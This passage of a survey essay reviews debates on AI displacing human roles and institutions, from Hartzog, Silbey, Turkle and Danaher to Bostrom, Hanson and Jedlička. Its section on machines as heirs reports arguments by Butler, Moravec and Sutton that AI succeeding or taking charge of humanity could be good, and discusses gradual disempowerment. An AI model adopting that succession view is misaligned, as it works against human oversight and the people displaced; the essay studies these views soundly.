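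Law is Hartzog and Silbey's strongest case. If the tax software could explain its bill in plain English and treated similar taxpayers alike, two of their objections would no longer apply, that nobody can explain the decision and that nobody can predict the next one. They also argue that sentencing depends on fuzzy categories, such as whether a defendant "takes responsibility", which call for human judgement and a story about what happened. Software might one day sort such cases as consistently as judges do. A defender of the aunt's view could still say that a court owes a prisoner both a correct sentence and reasons from somebody who could have decided otherwise and has to answer for the decision. The judge with ninety AI-drafted rulings a day does not give the prisoner such reasons.

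### Perlman's question

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"* in January 2026. In the abstract, reprinted in full in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he questions the standard Hartzog and Silbey use to judge AI. They seem to compare it with universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold the powerful to account. Perlman points out that real universities and courts often fall short of these ideals, and that AI might lessen some of their failings.

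Paul Horwitz, a legal scholar who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, highlights Perlman's example of people who cannot get a lawyer, for whom the alternative to imperfect AI help is usually no help at all. Perlman wants institutions to sort AI tools by their likely effects and adopt the ones that do more good than harm. Horwitz also jokes about Perlman's disclosure that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped draft the text, though Perlman says the points are nearly all his own.

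Hartzog and Silbey had conceded part of the point in their draft. They accept that institutions have been fragile and ineffective for some time, and they add in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. They insist only that adding AI makes these problems worse.

Horwitz partly defends Hartzog and Silbey. He finds Perlman's question somewhat beside the point because they are writing about the social relations that give institutions their purpose and authority, not the quality of what institutions produce. He also suggests that the two sides have different attitudes to risk. Perlman weighs benefits against drawbacks, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as taking precautions against a harm so large and irreversible that nobody should wait for such an assessment before acting.

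Horwitz thinks institutions began to decline before AI. In 2020 *New York Times* reporters attacked the editor of the opinion pages, over which they had no authority, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz takes this as a sign that people inside institutions had already stopped believing in their roles and rules. AI may only be speeding up that decline.

Perlman's question seriously weakens Hartzog and Silbey's forecast, because anyone who predicts that AI will destroy courts must also say how courts would have fared without it. It does less to weaken the claim that a court consists of people judging people. A tenant facing eviction is better off with a chatbot than with nobody, but she may still never have had a proper hearing. People who hold that view must say how much a proper hearing is worth compared with keeping her flat, and most tenants would choose to keep the flat.

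The two sides may be closer in practice than their titles suggest. In the March 2026 podcast *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog discussed the case for using tools built for particular institutions instead of general-purpose systems. That would involve the kind of sorting Perlman recommends, but it fits poorly with the draft, in which Hartzog and Silbey call AI a "poison pill" even when people deploy it as well as possible.

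### Machines that ask for nothing

The psychologist Sherry Turkle has studied people's attachments to machines, including robotic pets, for decades. In *Alone Together* (2011) she argued that people were coming to expect more from technology and less from one another. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) reports her complaint that life online gave people "the pleasures of companionship without the demands of friendship".

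Turkle argues, roughly, that people might miss the demands friends make because meeting them is part of friendship, even when it looks like a burden. For example, a friend might ring at five in the morning because she needs a lift to hospital. A chatbot can listen at that hour, but it will never need a lift, so its user is never asked for that kind of help.

Turkle (2023) also argued in *Artificial Intimacy*, a lecture at Harvard, that chatbots can only simulate empathy because they "have not known the arc of human life" and feel nothing of the losses people describe to them. This is the purest form of the aunt's view, and better replies from the chatbot would not answer the objection. The philosopher John Danaher, who defends friendship with robots, denies that friendship requires this much.

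Sherry Turkle also worries that relating to machines will change people. In an essay for The New York Times, she warned that children who relate too consistently to objects without empathy will lose their own empathy. The description of her 2026 book *Artificial Intimacy* on her website extends the worry to adults, who may start to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough". These are predictions, and experiments on loneliness and social contact could support or weaken them. In this argument, human company matters as a means of keeping people capable of empathy, whereas the objection that nobody is there does not depend on any such effect.

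In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh studies people who deal with people for a living, including teachers, doctors, therapists, chaplains and hairdressers. She calls what their jobs have in common "connective labour", meaning the work of understanding another person and conveying that understanding so that the person feels seen. This work often serves another purpose. For example, a pupil may work harder for a teacher who has noticed that he is good at fractions and frightened of reading aloud. But the pupil also values being noticed for its own sake, and that requires a person to notice him.

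Pugh directs much of her criticism at employers rather than at AI. Scripts, checklists and short appointments had already made much of this work mechanical. A nurse with seven minutes for each patient and a form to fill in may well seem colder than a chatbot. Pugh's readers can therefore answer Perlman that the poor service he compares AI with results partly from earlier decisions to save money on people. Pugh also worries that the rich will keep buying human attention while everyone else gets software.

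The philosopher Shannon Vallor's *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) asks how robots that look after the sick and old would affect the people who would otherwise do the caring. Most of the debate had been about the patients. Suppose a man with dementia insults his daughter every evening while she feeds him. By feeding him she may learn patience and how to tell fear from anger, and she can use both with other people. A robot could feed him just as well and wouldn't mind the insults, but she would lose this chance to learn. Vallor later called the loss of such abilities "moral deskilling", by analogy with the craft skills that factory workers lost to machines.

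This argument treats caring as a means of developing virtue, so one could object that other training, such as a simulator that insults its users, might serve instead. Vallor, however, draws on Aristotle's tradition in ethics, in which using a virtue is part of living well. On that view, a daughter who kept up her patience on a simulator but never needed it for anyone would still have missed something. Vallor does not want carers to suffer for the good of their characters. She accepts that carers without help can become exhausted and stop caring well, and that a robot that does some of the lifting might allow them to continue.

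### Habermas on talk, money and administration

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished two ways of coordinating what people do. People can talk until they agree, each giving reasons that the others may reject. Money and administrative power can also coordinate their actions without requiring them to agree. For example, a customer can buy bread without persuading the baker that she deserves it.

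Habermas accepted buying bread this way, because modern societies are too large to settle the supply of flour by discussion. But he thought that families, schools and public debate depend on talk. A child comes to accept a rule partly by asking why and getting an answer that makes sense to her. When payments and official procedures take over such areas, Habermas says that they "colonise the lifeworld", his term for the background of shared understanding that people rely on when they talk. The results include a loss of meaning, weaker bonds between people and psychological distress.

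A school that pays its pupils to read may get them to finish more books, but the payment can't make them find the books worth finishing. Besides a definition, Habermas thus offers a reason why such a substitute can't produce a shared understanding, since people reach one only by convincing one another.

Habermas was writing about cash and paperwork, so applying his argument to AI systems, which can hold a conversation, takes some extrapolation. In his account, a speaker who makes a serious claim vouches for its truth, her right to make it and her sincerity, and her listener can challenge her on any of these. A chatbot can defend the truth of what it writes, sometimes better than a person could, but it is much less clear that anybody is being sincere. A company may also profit from the length of the conversation, in which case the market has entered family life through conversation, and people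 may find this harder to recognise than a bill.

### Forster's Machine

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people of the future live underground, each alone in a small room where the Machine supplies food, music, medicine and a bath at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people and sees them on a glowing plate. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit because he wants to speak to her without the Machine. When she stumbles on the airship to see him, an attendant puts out a hand to steady her. Vashti is outraged because people no longer touch one another, and the attendant apologises for not letting her fall.

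Years later the Machine breaks down. Nobody understands enough of it to repair it, and everyone underground dies.

Readers can easily take the story as a warning against dependence, and the Machine's breakdown supports Kulveit and colleagues' fears about systems that people can neither steer nor repair. Testing the aunt's view requires imagining that the Machine never breaks down. Vashti is fairly content with her life. Anyone who still thinks something is badly wrong with it, and that this has to do with the attendant's hand, probably agrees with the aunt.

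Vashti's case isn't a clean test, though, because she is also physically weak and rarely leaves her room, and the authorities threaten Kuno with death for climbing to the surface without permission. A fair test would give her sunlight and the freedom to go outside. Her thousands of friends are also people, and the Machine only carries their conversations, so by one measure she has more human contact than a resident of the imagined town whose best friend is a chatbot. If her life is still impoverished, the same complaint may apply to much ordinary technology.

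### The telephone, the printed book and the welfare state

In Jotwell, Horwitz considers the objection that AI is no more dangerous to journalism than the change from typewriters and Linotype machines to computers. He thinks the objection is valid as far as it goes, since institutions often benefit from new technology, but that it misses Hartzog and Silbey's focus. Computers replaced typesetters, who suffered as a result, but reporters still argued with editors.

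In a footnote to their draft, Hartzog and Silbey put the telephone among the technologies that bring people together and social media among those that isolate them, and they place AI closer to social media. They don't argue for this, but one obvious argument is that a telephone has a person at the other end, so someone who rings her sister is dealing with her sister.

Vashti's plate also passes that test, which may be why Turkle doesn't rely on the test alone. In the Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), she says that intimacy and empathy develop face to face, and that people tell her they would rather text than talk because texting makes them feel less vulnerable. On her account, even messaging a real sister can be a way of avoiding her. Turkle's view also counts against some uses of the telephone, which she would probably accept, since she objects to the avoidance rather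 than the device itself.

Books are a harder case for this argument. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that written words cannot answer questions and only repeat themselves. A reader also owes a novel nothing. If companionship without demands is a problem, then so is preferring Jane Austen's novels to the company of one's neighbours.

One way to exempt books from this argument is to point to their authors. Crooked Timber's *The text is not the product* (2026) argues that a good text conveys a sense of a person "standing by the words". Austen meant what she wrote, even though she is now dead. Pointing to the author also helps defend Turkle's charge against chatbots, quoted in Cooperman's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), that whenever a program says "I", "it's a deception". The fictional narrator of *Jane Eyre* also says "I", but a real person, Charlotte Brontë, wrote her words. Turkle's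 charge is still weak, because most chatbot users know that they are talking to software. She can respond with her claim that they accept the performance anyway.

Whether a person stands by the words is a sensible test for work written partly by AI. Perlman's reply passes if he checked every sentence and would defend it in an argument, even though Claude drafted much of it. A judge who signs a ruling she hasn't read fails, even if she used the same software to draft it.

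The welfare state replaced a lot of the care that relatives, neighbours and churches used to provide, so a crude version of the aunt's view would condemn pensions. Habermas did not want to abolish the welfare state. He thought that legal entitlements give people real freedom, since an old woman with a pension doesn't have to flatter her son to get her rent paid. But to claim help she may have to describe her life in an official's categories, and she may then receive money for a problem that money can't solve. He distinguished tasks like paying her rent, which administration does well, from deciding how a family should live together, which its members have to talk out.

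Turkle makes a similar distinction in The New York Times. She says a technological cure for Parkinson's or Alzheimer's would be a blessing, but not a reason to build artificial companions. Vallor would let a robot lift the father if that keeps his daughter at the bedside. Both would let machines do the parts of a role that don't consist of dealing with people.

Proponents of this argument can still welcome most past technology and a fair amount of AI, including software that reads scans at the town's clinic. They also have to decide, for each role, which part consists of people dealing with people. That is easy for a friend and fairly easy for a radiologist. It is much harder for a teacher, because a child can learn fractions from a good program, and people disagree about how much of school consists of teaching such skills.

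## The arguments for welcoming displacement

The neighbour who remembers six-week waits at the clinic might object that the aunt talks about what people gave one another in the old roles but hardly mentions the burdens those roles placed on them. A teacher may have been fond of her pupils and still have spent her Sundays on paperwork because she was afraid of losing her contract.

Some writers welcome displacement because they expect people to live better once machines do the work. Others think that artificial minds could rightly inherit human society, even if people then counted for little or died out. Anyone can hold one of these views without the other, and many people who like the sound of early retirement would find the talk of heirs appalling. (A further claim, which Tom Davidson makes, is that handing decisions to aligned AI may be good.)

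### Danaher's case against paid work

Danaher (2019) argues in *Automation and Utopia* that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He defines work as anything people do for money or in the hope of it, which includes unpaid internships but not housework.

An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine defends the "structural badness thesis", which holds that the labour market in most developed countries has settled into a pattern that is very bad for many people and is getting worse. The essay does not claim that contented workers are deluded. Each person behaves sensibly within the pattern. A young academic who works through her weekends improves her chances of a permanent post, but if all her rivals do the same, they all lose their weekends and her chances are no better than before.

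Part of his complaint is about employers' power. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, he points out that employers may search bags, test for drugs and rearrange people's hours, which few voters would tolerate from a government. The insurer Aetna paid staff a bonus if they could prove they had slept eight hours. An employer who never uses these powers still has a hold over workers, because they have to keep him happy. They can resign, but most must then find another employer with similar powers.

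Companies have also moved jobs such as payroll, security and IT to outside contractors. This raises profits, but the workers lose secure contracts and take on costs the company used to bear. Tracking technology makes this easier, since a company can now monitor workers it doesn't employ. Work occupies people's minds at home, too. Danaher describes students who arrange their hobbies into "employability portfolios", and people who run marathons partly to impress employers.

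Much of the case for welcoming the displacement of work could equally support stronger unions and shorter hours. The economist David Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, criticises how both mainstream economists and "post-work" writers understand work, then proposes reforms. Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, accepts that reform would be the natural answer if life without work were no better. He therefore also argues that it would be better, because people who didn't need to earn could pursue whatever they thought worthwhile, provided that a basic income or something like it kept them from destitution.

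This is the weaker half of Danaher's case. In his review *What are we going to do?* (Dublin Review of Books, 2019), John Fanning thinks the book relies too heavily on a Gallup survey in which only 15 per cent of workers worldwide were "engaged" by their work, because such surveys force people to give one answer to a very complicated question. Someone bored by her job may also be worse off without it. But people who lose their jobs today live in a society that still expects them to have one, so their experience is an imperfect guide to the future Danaher describes.

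### Life as a game

Danaher concedes a difficulty with his own proposal, which is that machines able to take over the dull jobs would probably also take over scientific research and the relief of poverty, work that many people find deeply meaningful. *Automation and Utopia* also warns that automated systems may distract and manipulate people, make the world harder to understand, and turn people into "moral patients", who receive benefits but no longer make anything happen.

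One response is to keep up with the machines by merging with them, through implants and other enhancements. Danaher considers this "Cyborg Utopia" at length but rejects it. Nobody knows whether the technology will arrive in time, and if it did, enhanced people could end up working again.

Danaher prefers what he calls a Virtual Utopia, in which people leave the important tasks to machines and spend their time on family, friends and games. The games need not run on computers. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of a game, which has three parts. A golfer, for example, has the goal of getting a ball into a hole. She follows rules that make this harder, such as not carrying the ball there, and she accepts them because without them there would be no game. Danaher adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that winning serves no larger purpose, but the friendships and skills people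 gain while playing can still be real.

Danaher has several reasons for thinking that giving up medical research for golf would not be a bad exchange. The best concerns craft. A blacksmith who loves forging swords exercises skill, patience and judgement. Drawing on Richard Sennett and Alasdair MacIntyre, Danaher thinks people flourish by mastering such an activity for its own sake. The need to sell the swords interferes with this, because customers may want cheap ones. Nobody needs a hand-forged sword any more, so forging one would already be a game if the smith did not do it for money.

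Danaher also borrows from Hannah Arendt, who valued spontaneous action among other people above the endless labour of staying alive, though he admits that this will persuade only readers who accept her ranking. He defends idleness against Kant's view that people have a duty not to waste their talents. Following Brian O'Connor, he argues that a person who must please employers and customers is hardly living a life of her own choosing, whereas an idle person might be.

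Critics can object that a life without important tasks is a lesser one. Danaher's most interesting reply uses self-driving cars. If they become much safer than human drivers, someone who insists on driving puts other people at risk for her own satisfaction. The same could become true of surgeons and aid workers. This is a strong reason to step aside, but it doesn't show that a surgeon who steps aside will have a better life, and she may be miserable even if she owes it to her patients.

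Danaher opens his essay defending withdrawal with the *hikikomori*, roughly half a million young people in Japan who have retreated to their homes, though he does not recommend their way of life. He thinks jobs take people away from family and friends more than games would, and he cites basic income experiments whose recipients did not become idle. He concedes that nobody has been able to run such an experiment under full automation. The recipients also lived among neighbours who still went out to work, which may have affected how they spent their time.

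Danaher assumes that everyone will share fairly in what the machines produce, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a state would keep paying citizens it no longer needed. People absorbed in games would find it hard to notice if the payments stopped, although Danaher hopes that some would use their free time for politics, as the leisured classes of Greece and Rome did.

### Robots as friends

Soldiers in Iraq held a military funeral, with a 21-gun salute, for a bomb-disposal robot named Boomer. Danaher tells the story in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies to show how readily people become attached to machines. Few would deny that the soldiers were attached to Boomer, but a skeptic could still deny that it was anyone's friend.

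Danaher argues that robots can be friends, using Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful, friends who are fun, and friends who share values and make each other better people. Philosophers usually set four conditions for the last kind, and critics think robots fail all of them.

- **Mutuality.** Friends share values and interests. Critics say that a robot has no inner life and so has nothing to share. Danaher replies that future robots might have one, and that in any case nobody can look inside a human friend either. People judge their friends by how they behave. If a robot behaved as well and as consistently, its owner would have the same grounds for calling it a friend.
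- **Honesty.** Friends show themselves as they are. Critics say that manufacturers add a warm voice and sympathetic gestures to suggest a concern that isn't there. Danaher finds it hard to see where the deception lies if everything the robot does confirms that it cares. Should it turn out to serve its manufacturer, he points out that human friends betray people too.
- **Equality.** Neither friend looks down on the other. Critics say that a robot will always be too alien, far better than its owner at some things and hopeless at others. Danaher thinks it enough if the two seem to be on a roughly equal footing.
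- **Diversity.** Friends see each other in many settings, not just on the tennis court. Critics say that robots can do only a few things. Danaher expects engineers to solve this one.

Danaher's reply about mutuality is weaker than it looks. People infer that a friend has feelings partly because she has a brain and a history like theirs. Engineers can build a program to produce friendly behaviour, so the same behaviour from a program is poorer evidence that it has feelings. Danaher could correctly answer that ordinary people never reason this way about their friends, but they have never needed to work out whether a friend has feelings at all.

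The equality condition is harder to meet. *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that today's systems cannot return friendship because they cannot care about anyone. If they became able to care, they would be slaves, since people would own them, and a slave and a master cannot be good friends. This objection gets stronger as robots become more convincing. The only solution seems to be to let the robot leave, but few companies will sell a companion that is free to go.

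Danaher went further in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), which argues that robots can plausibly count as friends even by the Aristotelian ideal. Even if that argument fails, many human friendships also fall short of the ideal, and a robot could still be useful or fun. Helen Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* takes the middle position that friendship comes in degrees and that people could in theory have some degree of it with robots now.

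Danaher thinks robots could improve human relationships, despite the worry that undemanding robots will spoil people for human company. When a daughter looks after her frail father, he depends on her for everything, which makes it hard for them to meet as equals. If a robot did the washing and lifting, they might get back some of their friendship. In that case the robot would complement human contact. Danaher offers this as a possibility, without measurements, and it would depend on the daughter continuing to visit.

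### Bostrom's solved world

In the future Danaher describes, people still have their families and hobbies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Deep Utopia* (2024), asks what would remain if technology made even these pointless. He imagines that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and used it well, and now live in a "post-instrumental" condition, where nobody's effort is needed for any practical purpose. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) calls this an "existentialist threat", in contrast to the existential threat Bostrom wrote about in earlier work.

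In older utopias, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, people still fall ill and have to share out scarce goods, but they handle these problems better. Bostrom imagines a utopia without these problems. The writer Calum Chace describes the two stages that result. In "shallow redundancy", people have no jobs but can live meaningful lives doing things they enjoy. In "deep redundancy", the enjoyable things lose their point as well, since someone who gardens for the flowers has a machine that grows better ones, and someone who exercises for her health can get it without exercising.

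Bostrom doubts that parenting is safe from displacement. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that in a world where AI systems can do human work, they would be superhuman at child care too. A conscientious father might then face the same problem as a conscientious surgeon, because an evening with him would leave his son with a less skilful parent than an AI.

People in this world could also redesign their own minds to feel perfectly fulfilled instead of bored or sad, which makes the problem harder to state. Bostrom asks whether they would have anything to feel fulfilled about.

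His own answer is fairly hopeful. People would have pleasure, and probably far more of it than anyone has now. They could have worthwhile experiences, such as attending closely to music or mathematics, and do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes by choosing goals that require their own effort, as a golfer does. Some purposes would survive because they involve a particular person. For example, a machine cannot keep a promise on behalf of the person who made it, and a family tradition may require the family to take part.

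That last point is the best reply to the claim about parenting, and the aunt would recognise it. A boy may want his father to teach him to swim, and a superb instructor would not satisfy that wish. But the reply depends on the boy continuing to want his father, and in Bostrom's world somebody could change that wish too.

A sceptic might distrust artificial purposes. A golfer's goal matters to her only because she has decided it should, and if every goal were like that, people might find that hard to forget. The Economist points to groups such as aristocrats, athletes, monks and the retired, who already live partly without practical necessity. Many of them manage well, but the athlete has rivals to beat and the monk believes God is listening, so neither thinks he made up his purpose. The Economist also quotes John Maynard Keynes, who thought people would dread an age of leisure because they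 had been "trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". On his view, the difficulty might pass after a generation or two of practice.

### Machines as heirs

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer, who had been reading Darwin. Butler suggests that machines evolve much as animals do, with their usefulness to people playing the part of natural selection. Watches, for example, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He adds that people are creating their own successors by continually giving machines more power to regulate themselves.

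Butler writes that the machines that succeed us would be morally better than people, free of jealousy, greed and guilt. Humans would become to them what dogs and horses are to humans, and would probably be better off under their kindly rule than in their "present wild state". He adds, perhaps satirically, that eating meat has added more to animals' happiness than it has taken away.

Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed, repair and, above all, reproduce them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove this dependence, and Butler himself allows that machines may eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own. He sets out most of the case for artificial heirs but does not hold it, since he ends the letter by calling for the immediate destruction of every machine and adds that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

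The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed the prospect of machines displacing humanity. His *Mind Children* (1988) describes intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will learn from people, outgrow them and leave to seek their own fortunes while humanity, like an elderly parent, fades away. He thought this no sadder than the ordinary succession of generations, because he believed that culture rather than genes carries most of what people value about themselves, and that machines could inherit it.

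Many parents would only partly accept the comparison of artificial agents to children. They hope their children will outlive them, but they don't expect the children to be the reason they die, and they usually want grandchildren.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, is the best-known recent defender of welcoming displacement. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports the four predictions behind his view, which are that humanity has no global consensus, that researchers will eventually create true intelligence, that it will surpass present human intelligence, and that power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. Anyone who accepts all four will expect AI systems to end up in charge, whatever people prefer.

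The last prediction is doubtful, at least as a general law, because the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. Sutton could reply that the gap between AI and humans will be far larger than any gap between people, and the history of humans and other animals would support him.

None of the four predictions implies that the outcome is good, since something inevitable may still be dreadful, and Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. In *The future of AI*, he calls AI the next big step in the development of the universe and urges people to embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told an audience that human beings are not the final form of existence and that people should celebrate AI's achievements as extensions of their own civilisation, and he warned against keeping AI systems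 in an inferior position. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he calls the result an "unalloyed good", though he expects it to take several decades.

Sutton also makes a political argument, comparing attempts to control AI centrally, out of fear, to attempts to control people in the same way. He thinks both humans and AI systems will flourish through decentralised cooperation. Such cooperation has worked well among people who had something to offer one another, so Sutton would need to show that humans will still have something to offer.

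Succession could happen before anyone wins this debate. The LessWrong forum discussion of *Alignment and succession* includes the point that some versions of gradual disempowerment violate nobody's property rights, so they could happen lawfully even if every philosopher opposed them.

### Hanson's society of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes how the heirs would live, which neither Moravec nor Sutton does in much detail. Hanson's heirs are "ems", or emulations. To make an em, a company scans a particular human brain, copies its structure into a computer model and runs the model, which then thinks and talks as that person would. Moravec had imagined a similar procedure, in which a robot surgeon replaces a conscious patient's brain with a simulation a little at a time.

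Hanson makes one large assumption, that ems arrive before other kinds of AI can do most jobs, and tries to change nothing else. He applies ordinary findings from economics and neighbouring fields to workers who are software. He pictures a competitive world with little regulation because economists understand that case best, and he describes what he thinks would happen rather than what he would like.

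The wages follow from supply and demand. Let $w$ be what an em can earn in a year and $c$ the yearly cost of the computer, energy and cooling that it runs on. As long as $w > c$, somebody can profit by making another copy. Each copy adds to the supply of labour and pushes $w$ down, until

$$w \approx c.$$

Ems therefore earn just enough to keep running. Human wages have mostly stayed above subsistence in modern times because an economy can grow faster than people can raise children, but anyone can copy an em in moments. As computers get cheaper, the cost $c$ of running an em falls, and the wage $w$ falls with it, soon below what a human could live on. Humans then cannot compete for work. Although ems are poor, they live mostly in virtual reality, where a handsome apartment costs almost nothing and nobody goes hungry, but they have to work nearly all the time.

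Copying also determines who the workers are. An employer who can hire any number of copies of the best lawyer has no reason to hire the second best. Hanson thinks most ems would descend from very few humans, perhaps fewer than a thousand. All the copies of one person form a clan. Members know one another's minds better than siblings do, so they trust one another easily, and a clan can insure its members, advise them and answer for their conduct. It also has to guard its reputation, since an employer cheated by one copy will be wary of the rest.

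Firms can train one em thoroughly and then copy it, which spreads the cost of training over thousands of workers. They can also copy a whole team that gets on well. For a short task, a firm might make a copy that works for a few hours and then ends or retires to a very slow speed. A manager can run faster than her staff and so keep up with more of them.

Speed also explains why ems who work together crowd their hardware into a few huge, dense cities. Ems can run up to a thousand times faster than human minds. A signal at the speed of light takes a thousandth of a second to travel 150 kilometres and back, a delay that a human wouldn't notice but that would feel like a full second to an em running a thousand times faster. Running faster costs more money, so speed becomes a mark of rank, and fast ems look down on slower ones.

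In Robin Hanson's scenario, the economy might double every month once factories can produce workers, in the form of emulated human minds ("ems"), as well as machines. Humans have retired and live on their investments. These grow as fast as the economy, so even modest savings soon become a fortune, but people without savings need charity. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because the same laws protect their own. Beren Millidge doubts this kind of security, pointing to the English aristocracy.

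Hanson's method supports some of his conclusions better than others. If workers can be copied freely and nobody restricts it, falling wages are hard to avoid. He also predicts that ems will return to the religious attitudes of farming societies, because poor people have tended to hold such values and rich people to drop them. This prediction extends a loose historical pattern to minds whose circumstances are unlike any farmer's. His large assumption about brain emulation also looks weaker now that companies have built capable AI systems without scanning anyone's brain. But the wage argument still holds, because it applies to any software that can do a person's job.

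Hanson answers readers who dislike this future by arguing that a forager would probably have been horrified by modern office life, yet the people who live it think their lives are worth living. If ems think so too, and there are vastly more of them than there ever were humans, the change could be an improvement by a simple count of lives.

### A society with nobody in it

That count includes the ems only if they are conscious. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a society richer and more complex than any today, in which no being is conscious or has welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". Scott Alexander, who quotes the passage on Slate Star Codex, thinks many possible futures end up this way.

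The main objection to artificial heirs is that they may not be conscious, in which case nobody benefits from the inheritance. If Butler's machines feel nothing, their perpetual calm does them no good, and if the same is true of the agents in Hanson's economy, nobody enjoys the wealth it creates. Such successors would no more be heirs than a recording of a child would be. If the successors are conscious, somebody does benefit, and critics have to rely on other objections, such as the loss of humanity itself.

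Among possible successors, ems seem the most likely to be conscious. An em reproduces the workings of a human brain, and many philosophers think that consciousness depends on those workings and not on the material. An em would also insist that it was conscious, for the same reasons as the original person. Philosophers who tie consciousness to living tissue remain unconvinced. It is much harder to judge whether a chatbot trained on human writing is conscious, because it may have merely learned how people describe their feelings.

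Even a society that began with conscious ems might not keep them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom imagines uploaded minds in an open market. They learn to separate their abilities into modules, and find that hiring a first-rate module for arithmetic, say, costs less than maintaining their own. Competition pushes them to hand over one ability after another, until there is a great deal of clever processing but no complete mind that could be aware of it. Bostrom calls this "The Mindless Outsourcers". He thinks preventing it would require a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which is roughly the opposite of what Sutton recommends.

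Defenders answer that consciousness may be part of how an efficient mind works, in which case competition would preserve it. Evolution did produce conscious animals, though it worked with nerve cells and may have had no more efficient way. Bayesian Investor's *Ems evolve* (2017) complains that people sometimes seem to use the worry as an excuse to oppose Hanson's scenario. The complaint is partly fair, because competition could also erode what people value in a purely biological population, only more slowly. Someone who admires knowledge or complexity for its own sake could also argue that a brilliant civilisation has value even if nothing in it is conscious. Sutton's talk of the universe's development would fit that view, but most people would want a better reason to accept human extinction.

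The uncertainty also counts against treating AI systems as mere equipment. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, points out that mass-produced digital minds might benefit enormously from few resources. If so, ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe. But naively respecting those interests could be disastrous for humanity, because giving resources to whoever benefits most might leave people with nothing.

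## The argument that society will resist and redirect the change

Writers who fear displacement and writers who welcome it mostly agree that people will let it happen. Sceptics expect resistance, with the town's parents revolting before the last teacher leaves. In August 2026 Jedlička gave these sceptics a theory. He argues that forecasts of gradual decline are unlikely to come true as written because they leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them.

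### The charge of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. In a weaker version, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters most. Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. remain largely determinist, at least in how they construct their scenarios, even though they discuss economics, culture and politics.

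Jedlička's main complaint is that both papers count only positive feedback, and so treat people as onlookers. Feedback is positive when a process's effects speed it up, as when the teacher shortage leads schools to buy more AI tutors. Negative feedback slows the process down, as when parents who dislike the tutors vote out the council. He partly blames the omission of negative feedback on the papers' reliance on systems theory, which he thinks captures conflict and individual choice badly.

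Jedlička finds a more extreme case in a 2025 model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. They assume "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources, which rules out protests, new laws and people cutting off the electricity. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

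The charge of determinism fits Ishizaki and Sugiyama better than it fits Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss voting, boycotts and revolution. They argue that all of these will work less well once institutions stop needing people. That is a claim about competition and incentives, and it could be wrong without being determinist. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario also includes riots, but they make the collapse worse. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that neither paper works out what happens if large numbers of people organise against the change while they still have some power.

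### How people might change the course

Jedlička therefore describes several "social mechanisms", meaning recurrent ways in which people and institutions alter what a technology does.

People act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not it is true. If depositors think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Jedlička thinks that when a company lays off staff because of a bad business decision but the public blames AI, the public's view matters more than the real cause.

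He presents interpretation mainly as something that could slow displacement, but in a bank run it speeds up the bank's failure. Similarly, a widespread belief that displacement by AI is inevitable could help bring it about.

Beliefs matter more once people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists. Movements then adopted his theory and tried to bring about what it described, while their opponents organised against them. Jedlička imagines AI dividing society in a similar way, into "AI-loyalists", who depend on AI companies for their living, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or their independence. He thinks displaced workers may organise better than earlier ones did because many of them are highly skilled professionals. But in his account the loyalists would have a great deal of money and political power, so the radicals might lose.

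Early decisions can also restrict later ones, which social scientists call path dependence. British railway companies fought over how far apart to lay their rails until Parliament settled the matter with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty others. Jedlička expects similarly lasting effects from early choices about AI, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to run or keep them on their own servers. A few people who act early might therefore achieve what a mass movement could not achieve later. But path dependence also supports the pessimists' argument. A town that closes its teacher training college will find it hard to reverse the decision, even if parents come to regret it.

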